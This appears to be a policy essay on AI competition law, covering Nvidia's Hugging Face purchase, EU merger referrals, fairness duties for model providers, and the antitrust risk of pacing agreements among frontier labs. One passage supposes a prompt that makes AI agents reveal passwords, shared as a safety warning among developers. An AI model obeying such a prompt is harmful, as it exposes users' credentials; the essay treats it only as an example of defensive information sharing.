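| Interoperability duty | Customers who can't switch or combine products | Digital Markets Act; US court orders | Order that Google share search data |
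| Separation | A company's conflict of interest between two businesses | US court orders after a monopoly ruling; UK market investigations | None |

### Market studies

In a market study, an authority collects evidence about an industry without accusing anyone. The FTC used one to get the cloud companies' contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA worried that these companies could withhold chips or data from rivals, steer customers to their own models, and strengthen each other's positions through partnerships. By December 2025 it had taken no formal action on those concerns.

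A competition authority's study of an industry can lead to a case. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and the country's competition authority published a study of the AI industry the following June. According to Kirkwood, the study found that Nvidia was probably abusing its dominance, though only a formal decision could establish that. In July 2026, nearly three years after the raid, the authority said its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

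### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish open-weight models, with more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Nvidia's announcement. Hugging Face sells no chips, so the purchase wouldn't raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the chip market. The concern is that Nvidia could use the website to protect its chip business.

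Officials at the US Justice Department have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. This comes from a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, which NDTV carried as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden and also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, which make software for managing AI chips and supercomputers. The inquiry may lead to nothing. It was still open after 9 November, according to Boursorama's *GUIDE EXPLICATIF-Quelles sont les différentes enquêtes menées par les autorités fédérales*. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

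Authorities usually ask whether the buyer would have both the ability and the incentive to shut out rivals. Suppose that favouring Nvidia's chips drove away a third of Hugging Face's business. Its annual revenue is only $150 million, according to Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, so it would lose $50 million a year. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of every extra dollar of chip sales, it would recover that loss by selling about $71 million more chips a year:

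50 / 0.70 ≈ 71

That is a small amount for a company with most of the market, so the incentive is plausible. But Nvidia also has a reason not to interfere with the platform. Open models run mostly on its chips, so it benefits when more people use those models. Developers can also copy their models to another site, and Hugging Face would be worth far less than $12.93 billion if they left.

Nvidia has promised that users won't need its chips and that Hugging Face will keep supporting competing hardware. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects this promise to become the central issue in the reviews. The promise rules out the crudest kind of exclusion, but Fortune (2026) describes a debate about subtler influence. Nvidia could keep its promise and still make its own chips the default or prepare popular models for them first. Its announcement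 also leaves out how long the promise lasts and who would check that it is kept.

An authority could turn the promise into a binding order. In October 2026 the FTC let the advertising group Publicis buy LiveRamp, which connects marketing data for Publicis and its competitors, on condition that Publicis accept limits on its conduct, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026). A similar order for Hugging Face could require equal treatment of rival chips and stop Nvidia's sales staff from seeing which companies use them. Someone would have to inspect the platform's rankings and default settings for years. Blocking the deal would need less supervision, but Hugging Face would go without Nvidia's money and engineers.

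### Can Europe review the deal?

American companies must notify regulators of deals above a certain price, so Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face easily qualifies for review. The EU's main test requires at least two of the companies to each have turnover of more than €250 million a year in the EU. The purchase fails this test because Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is only about €129 million, at the exchange rate used in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (Ossowski, 2026). A second test lowers the threshold to €100 million but also requires minimum sales in at least three member states. To reach that threshold, Hugging Face would need to earn at least 77 per cent of its revenue in the EU.

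Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which shows why turnover is a poor measure of such a company's importance. Germany and Austria also have tests based on a deal's price, which might apply if Hugging Face does enough business there. About half of the company's employees work in Paris, but France's claim to review the deal is weaker than that suggests, because since September 2026 at least two parties to a deal must normally each have French turnover above €80 million, according to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026).

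Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a member state can ask the European Commission to review a deal that is too small to meet the normal thresholds. The EU's highest court limited this power in September 2024, when it ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that the Commission can't accept a request from a member state that has no power to review the deal itself.

Some countries can review deals that fall below their usual merger thresholds. Italy's competition authority can "call in" such a deal if it sees a concrete risk to competition. It used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company with negligible revenue, and then referred the case to the European Commission, which found no competition problem and cleared the purchase. The Open Markets Institute replied that Europe was already too dependent on one chip supplier and that the Commission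 should have investigated in depth.

Nvidia sued even though it had won approval, because it objects to the review itself. It argues that Italy's power is too vague and discretionary to support a referral, and that Italy asked too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-15/25*, 2025). The practical complaint about such powers, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, is that companies can't quickly tell whether an authority will call in their deal. At a hearing in March 2026, judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026).

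The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If the Commission wins, any country that can call in the Hugging Face deal could refer it to the Commission. If Nvidia wins because the court finds Italy's power too vague, the Commission will probably no longer be able to accept such referrals, although the countries could still review the deals themselves. A win for Nvidia on timing alone would have a narrower effect. Countries have 15 working days to request a referral, so the court's view of when that period starts could decide whether it is already too late to refer the Hugging Face deal. The ruling could also be overturned on appeal, as in the Illumina case, where the higher court reversed the General Court's judgment for the Commission two years later.

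If the Commission gets the case, a judgment of 9 September 2026 will help it. The General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block the purchase of the flight agency eTraveli by Booking, which had 60 to 70 per cent of online hotel-agency services. The two businesses didn't overlap, according to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*, but the purchase would have given Booking another source of hotel customers. The court accepted that a deal can be unlawful because it preserves a market where competition is already weak. Hugging Face could similarly bring customers to Nvidia, though the Commission would need evidence that the website affects which chips people buy. Even after a deal closes, a national authority could investigate whether a dominant company abused its position by making the purchase.

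### Partnerships and shareholdings

Companies can avoid much of merger review by licensing another company's technology and hiring its staff instead of buying it. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from the chip startup Groq, and it hired the company's engineers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked whether Nvidia had designed the deal to avoid merger law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Justice Department officials have since examined whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought Groq processors and networking equipment, NDTV reports.

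Minority stakes are also hard to control. Investors don't have to notify the American agencies when they buy non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. In March 2026 the agencies asked for comments on whether to change several exemptions, including those for minority purchases and for shares held "solely for investment", according to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026). The agencies expected to decide on next steps by the end of the year.

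Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has reviewed the partnerships individually. In 2024 and 2025, it decided that its merger powers didn't cover Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic or Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it.

The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up a partnership between a cloud company and an AI developer. In November 2024, after winning a monopoly case over Google's search engine, it asked the judge to make Google sell its AI stakes, including the one in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing its investor would harm it, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. A forced sale might have made Anthropic more independent, or left it without enough money to compete with Google. Because developers need so much capital, limiting what cloud companies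 can do with a stake seems safer to me than banning the investment. A rule could, for example, stop them from seeing a rival's plans or demanding exclusivity.

### A duty to treat application firms fairly

Most companies that build AI applications rent a model from a frontier developer, which may sell a competing application. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose barring model providers from unjust discrimination against these customers in price, speed or quality. They would also bar a provider from cutting off a customer for competing with it, or using a customer's data to copy that customer's product. They base the proposal on the old duties of railway, telegraph and telephone companies to serve everyone fairly.

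Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Ramzanali and Wheeler expected similar conflicts at Cursor, another coding tool, if SpaceX bought it. SpaceX did buy it, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models.

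Pricing can exclude a competitor without any cut-off. Suppose that a startup pays $60 a month per customer for access to a model and spends $15 on everything else, so it has to charge $75. The developer can run the same model for $20, spend the same $15, and sell its own tool for $50 at a profit. A common test for this "margin squeeze" requires that

p ≥ w + d

where p is the price of the developer's own application, w is what it charges competitors for the model, and d is the remaining cost of running the application. To pass the test, the developer would have to raise its own price to $75 or cut the startup's bill to $35. Customers would prefer the cut, but the rule doesn't guarantee it, and checking w is difficult when the developer sells through subscriptions with changing limits.

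The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a company with no duty to supply a competitor doesn't break antitrust law just by squeezing that competitor's margin. Ramzanali and Wheeler therefore want Congress or the states to pass new rules. EU law treats a margin squeeze as an abuse, but only by a dominant company. Authorities have also used EU competition law against a frontier developer for refusing to give rivals access. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own case.

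The EU's Digital Markets Act bans self-preferencing, tying and discriminatory access without requiring proof of dominance in each case. But it applies only to listed services of companies the European Commission has named as gatekeepers. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. The Act covers Google's search engine and Meta's WhatsApp, but it gives no similar protection to a startup that rents access to Claude or GPT.

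A fairness rule could weaken developers' incentive to invest, since part of the return on a better model comes from the applications built on it. Developers may also have honest reasons to favour some customers, such as a shortage of computing power. The word "unjust" allows for those reasons, but a regulator or court would have to decide which are genuine.

### Project Glasswing and access to the strongest models

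In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to repair their software. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

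Defenders of this arrangement say it gives the people who fix flaws a head start. If a company needs 60 days to repair a flaw and distribute the update, releasing the model to everyone at once would give attackers up to 60 days to exploit the flaw. Large software companies are also the natural partners, since a single fix to Windows or Android protects a huge number of people.

Critics say a private company is choosing which firms win. A security startup that competes with CrowdStrike has to sell a weaker product while it waits for access, and it may lose customers for years if they sign long contracts with competitors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have access and have also invested in Anthropic, but a list based only on security would probably include them too. The smaller firms that didn't get access would be better evidence of favouritism. If Anthropic refused a company with good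 security controls but accepted a similar one that spends more on Claude, the safety explanation would look weak.

Current law gives excluded firms little help. In the United States, even a monopolist can generally choose its customers, unless it agrees with others to shut someone out. In Europe, a dominant company may have to justify a refusal. The Commission's new guidelines on abuse of dominance cover such justifications, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). But Anthropic had about a third of business use in 2025, which would rarely count as dominance. A complainant would have to define a much narrower market, such as models that can find serious software flaws on their own.

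Anthropic could address many of the critics' objections by publishing its criteria for access, which would not give the model to attackers. It could also set a date for reviewing each restriction and let an outside body hear appeals. These steps matter more if restricted access becomes permanent, and Anthropic was still limiting its Mythos models to vetted organisations in November.

### Interoperability and separation

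An interoperability duty requires a company to let rival products work with its own. This could matter a lot for personal AI agents, which need access to a user's email, calendar and files. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around their assistants. Many of these products share data with the assistant or steer people to it. A user may stay with Gemini because it can read their Gmail, even if another agent is better.

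Courts and regulators have started to apply such duties to Google. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and banned exclusive contracts for its Gemini app. Google appealed. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android functions that Gemini uses.

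Britain can impose similar duties on companies that the CMA has given "strategic market status". The CMA gave Google this status in search in October 2025. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant. As Kirkwood reports, the CMA has also recommended considering an investigation of computing power under the same law, but no frontier developer has the status for its models alone.

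Separation would remove the conflict of interest altogether. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed in 2024 that companies at one layer of the AI supply chain could be barred from owning businesses at another. Google might then have to choose between renting computing power to Anthropic and competing with it. But Google would lose the savings from integration, including those from designing its chips and models together.

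No authority has yet separated an AI developer from its other businesses. Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to challenge Google in search. Britain's competition authority has the unusual power to order a sale after a full market investigation, even if a company has broken no law. It used this power to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. Using it on Google or Nvidia would be much harder, since their main operations are in the United States.

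### Would more developers mean better oversight?

The EU's competition chief thinks that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Regulators do learn something from having several developers. If one company says a safety test is impossible, another may already be running it. Suppose that a regulator judges each developer against the average of the others, and that each company's result contains an independent random error of typical size σ. With n developers, the typical error in that average is

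σ / √(n − 1)

It is σ with two developers, half of σ with five, and a third of σ with ten. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few developers, while the work of inspecting them keeps growing. A team of 100 inspectors could send 20 to each of five developers, but only 10 to each of ten. More developers could also speed up the race, as most of the models of AI races predict.

Many of the remedies don't create this problem, because they leave the number of frontier developers unchanged. A neutrality order for Hugging Face would protect rival chip makers, a non-discrimination rule would protect coding startups, and blocking a merger between two developers would keep the present number. Other remedies could add competitors at the frontier, such as splitting a developer's research teams into two companies, or giving newcomers cheap computing power and the leaders' data. Some remedies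 of the first kind might eventually do so too, because a protected application company could earn enough to train its own frontier model.

On safety grounds, I would therefore start with remedies that stop the leading developers from extending their power to chips, applications and distribution. Remedies that add frontier developers are easier to defend once every developer has to meet enforceable safety rules. The case for adding developers is also stronger if their number falls to two or three, because a regulator would then have few developers to compare and a few executives would hold much more power.

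A fairness rule needs a safety exception. If a customer's product lets people use a model to hack into hospitals, the developer must be able to cut it off within minutes. A developer could abuse that exception to cut off a customer that competes with it, so the rule could allow an immediate suspension but require the developer to send its reasons to a regulator within a few days, and to restore access and pay damages if the danger was a pretext.

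## May competing developers agree to slow down?

A developer can cut off a dangerous customer without consulting its rivals. Slowing its own research is harder to do alone, because rivals may overtake it. A pacing agreement, in which competing developers agree to slow the development or release of more capable models, is meant to solve this. In Gan's model of the AI race, a speed rule that bound every lab reduced the risk far more than a merger from three labs to two. But competition law is strictest about agreements that hold products back. US carmakers' joint work on smog began with the government's encouragement, but the Justice Department later accused the companies of using it to delay pollution controls.

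### Amodei's three steps

The idea isn't new. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead, a passage that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

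Dario Amodei made a fuller proposal in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He wanted developers to slow down but not stop. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he gave two reasons for acting now: AI was speeding up AI research faster than safety work could follow, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

His first step was for each company to admit embedded evaluators, which it can do alone. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI build new AI. The third step would extend the limits to non-democratic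 countries, with international inspections.

Amodei admitted that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as mediation or a waiver of competition law. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he thought regulating all American frontier developers would work best, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

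*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

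AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators. Amodei had called for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies can already legally discuss many safety problems, while a joint slowdown is close to what the Sherman Act was written to prevent.

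### How a court would judge the agreement

Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement between competitors unreasonably restrains trade under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal per se. In these cases, the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed and caused an injury, but the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

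Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with a milder restriction.

Which method applies depends mainly on whether the restriction is "naked" or "ancillary". A naked restriction has no purpose beyond limiting competition, while an ancillary one helps a genuine joint project work. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, €260 million in total for coordinating how they negotiated its price. Yet chemical companies may sometimes agree on prices as part of a joint venture that makes something new, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals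 Industry*. Similarly, two AI developers that build a shared testing laboratory could agree not to misuse each other's secrets. An agreement only that neither will release a better model before June looks like a naked restriction.

Good motives don't make a naked restriction on competition legal. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, was illegal. The Court ruled this way even though it assumed that higher fees had improved the defendants' representation.

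The Supreme Court has also rejected safety as a justification for reducing competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

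Safety can still count in an agreement's favor when it makes competition work better. If a common test lets hospitals compare how often models give harmful advice, they can choose more confidently, and developers have a reason to improve. A joint halt is harder to defend this way because courts usually look for benefits to customers in the affected market, and most of the people a halt protects may never buy a model. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause after a failed safety test, given how catastrophic the risks are, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

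They have good reason to hesitate, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. According to the OECD, the price of a given quality of AI has been falling by about half each year. If a pact delayed every price cut by t years, the overcharge, as a share of what customers paid, would be

1 − 2^(−t)

For a three-month delay, this is about 16 per cent. Applied to the $27 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI together earned in the third quarter of 2026, it comes to $4.3 billion for each quarter of delay, or $12.9 billion after trebling. This estimate is probably too high, because cheaper chips and open-weight models would still push prices down during a pause. However, each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole sum.

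### From a shared warning to an agreed halt

Suppose Anthropic finds that a certain prompt makes AI agents reveal passwords, and it warns Google and OpenAI. This is the easiest case to defend, because the warning is technical and nobody promises to change what they sell or when. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, already have an agreement to share such information. The antitrust risk rises if the warning includes release dates or training budgets, or if the companies jointly decide to cut off a customer.

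A shared test is usually lawful if each developer decides for itself how to respond to the results. But the leading developers might design a test that their rivals can't pass. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. A test that required developers to be able to switch off every copy of their model would similarly exclude all open-weight models. Such a test might also address a real danger, so a court would have to examine how the developers chose it and who had a say.

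Developers that adopt a common release threshold promise not to sell a model that fails it. They could argue that the promise is ancillary to a certification scheme that buyers value, but it directly limits output. Having an outside auditor set the threshold helps only a little. Felstead explains that if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, one company's failed test can still hold back another company's product. It would be legally safer for the auditor to publish which models passed and leave developers free to sell the others, though a reckless developer could then ignore the result.

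An agreed halt to training is the hardest case. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who then pause work on similar models until they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety conditions. If pausing is purely voluntary, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but each developer may expect the others to carry on. If the companies sign a binding pact, a court could treat it as a naked limit on output, and the commitments, inspections and penalties that make it work are also the best evidence that it exists.

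Companies would need those inspections, because a hidden training run could be worth billions. If inspectors have a chance p of noticing such a run in any month, and the run takes m months, it escapes with probability

(1 − p)^m

If inspectors have an independent 20 per cent chance each month of detecting a prohibited training run, a four-month run has a 41 per cent chance of escaping detection. If the monthly chance of detection is 50 per cent, that falls to 6 per cent. A pact with weak inspections would therefore slow mainly the developers that comply with it.

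### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint cites no signed agreement, leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan.

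The plaintiffs treat the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. But a company can endorse a slower pace without agreeing with its competitors to adopt one, and competitors may lawfully make similar choices independently. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, although it could also describe lawful safety testing. The plaintiffs must show what the companies agreed to and how it hurt customers. The companies can point out that they have kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in November.

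In late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceX's division could leave the case and go to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Even if the suit fails, executives may learn from it to discuss slowing down in private. That would be bad for both competition and safety, since secret talks are much harder to check.

### What protection is available?

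| Protection | What it could cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement on cybersecurity information | Technical warnings about flaws and attacks | Doesn't settle agreements on pace or release dates |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Excludes most restrictions on members' separate research |
| Business review letter | A particular plan that companies describe in advance | Doesn't stop private or state lawsuits |
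| New guidelines on collaboration | Could explain when a safety agreement gets the rule of reason | Still in preparation in July 2026; wouldn't bind courts |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Coordinated delays in training, testing or use | Protects nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Limit set by law | Any halt that the law requires | Needs new legislation |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government also face ordinary damages instead of triple damages, which in the example above would mean $4.3 billion instead of $12.9 billion. This could help developers build a shared laboratory. But the act generally doesn't protect partners who restrict each other's research outside the venture, which is the purpose of a halt.

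In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Stanley Woodward, who leads its Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. A letter can reassure companies more about a test or a warning system than about a long pause, because the department can change its mind. President Trump nominated a new head of the division in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

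Woodward has also pointed to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. For more complicated cooperation, companies relied on the agencies' general guidelines from 2000 until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies were still working on a replacement in mid-2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead had argued in Lawfare that new guidance should commit the agencies to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

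If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Developers can also lobby together for such a law, because competition law exempts joint petitions to government. Informal approval from officials does not give competitors the same protection. In 1940, oil companies accused of price-fixing argued that federal officials had known of their programme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would therefore be a weak defence for a joint slowdown.

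Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a middle way. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) would exempt a coordinated delay if the companies first gave the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific security risk and the scope of the restriction. Companies receiving shared information would have to use it for security and have controls against other uses. The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove it met the conditions. A version filed in the House in June also required notice to the FTC (House Rules Committee, 2026).

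Google and Health-ISAC, which shares security warnings among health organisations, support the bill (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Senators had at one stage secured a narrow AI antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026).

The bill is weak because it requires companies to give notice but not to get approval. According to PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased security risks, but the law would shield the companies' submissions from public disclosure, so the public might not learn which danger had led them to act. An American exemption also would not protect developers in Europe, where the European Commission fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhaust.

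### Is an exemption "moat-digging"?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded to the requests in September by saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". New rules could raise the cost of entry, while an exemption would let existing developers compete less. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar worries, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

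A slowdown could be profitable. If all the leading developers halved the computing they use for training, research and internal work, Anthropic could free about $3 billion worth of computing every six months, judging by its spending in the first half of 2026, without falling behind the others. It has more demand than it can serve, so it could sell that capacity to customers.

According to a post archived by The Code, Anthropic's side replies that its preferred version would limit only the best models and leave those catching up alone, which would hurt the leaders' business. This is plausible, since open-weight models trail by only about four months, and a halt of that length that exempted them could erase much of the leaders' advantage. But the leaders would then have a strong reason to ask for limits on the followers too. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe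 if the least cautious developers caught up. Limiting more companies for that reason would also protect the leaders from competition.

Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, says existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, says AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Both are right that a developer can delay an unsafe model by itself, but their argument is less convincing if the danger comes from competition between developers.

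Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central factor deterring developers from working together. Even so, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly cooperating by April against Chinese companies that copied their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, declined to discuss that case but said his staff monitored such cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

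The antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November mostly opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance, according to its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. The panel was small and anonymous, so its answers illustrate the arguments but don't show how common each view is among experts.

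*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and favours structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act already provides a model for supervised talks. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the companies get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Its use for a halt in AI training has not been tested, but the procedure is much stricter than sending a notice.

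Guidance seems enough for shared warnings and common tests. But it can't protect an agreed halt from private lawsuits, and none of the officials who oppose an exemption has said that such a halt would be legal. A halt needs a statute, which may take time. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that both parties are interested in rules for frontier models, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

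### Why nuclear operators policed themselves better than chemical makers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect each other's plants. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to a plant for about two weeks, grades it, and discusses the results with the heads of the other utilities. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The government's regulator also became stricter in those years, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone.

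The utilities had strong reasons to expose a careless member. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book, because another accident anywhere could have closed every plant. Their insurer used INPO's grades to set premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a reactor down. The commission's power mattered a great deal at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

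The chemical industry also reacted to a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow safety and environmental principles. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results by using government data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for plant size and the kinds of chemicals they made.

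Members did not improve faster than the others, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high pollution were also more likely to join. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants. In the programme's early years, companies largely assessed themselves. A poor performer had little reason to fear expulsion and could benefit from the programme's reputation while others made the improvements. The association later required outside certification.

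Both industries feared a shared disaster, so that fear alone wasn't enough. Nuclear operators also faced expert inspectors, insurers who used the inspection results, and a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers share the fear and are few enough to watch one another closely, but no regulator in the United States can halt their training runs.

AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities did in the 1980s. Most of those utilities had captive customers, so one could explain a faulty valve to another without losing business. An AI developer that discloses a serious flaw may help a competitor win its largest customer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports from the public, although the regulator can read them. That secrecy may encourage frankness among utilities, but it would be a poor model for the AI industry, where outsiders already struggle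 to learn about incidents.

### How to share dangers without agreeing on silence

Developers should share facts about dangers without sharing their product plans. A useful warning describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how to fix it. It doesn't need to include prices, customer names, training budgets or release dates. An independent body with its own technical staff could receive the warnings and remove commercial details before passing them on. Sales and strategy staff should not have access to the warnings, and the body should keep records that competition authorities can inspect.

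A developer that warns its competitors should send the same warning to a public authority at the same time. It should also promptly tell the people affected, and tell the public after a fixed period. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A longer delay should require a public official to give a written reason and renew it. No member should have to promise not to publish its own findings, because such a promise would turn the warning system into an agreement to keep secrets.

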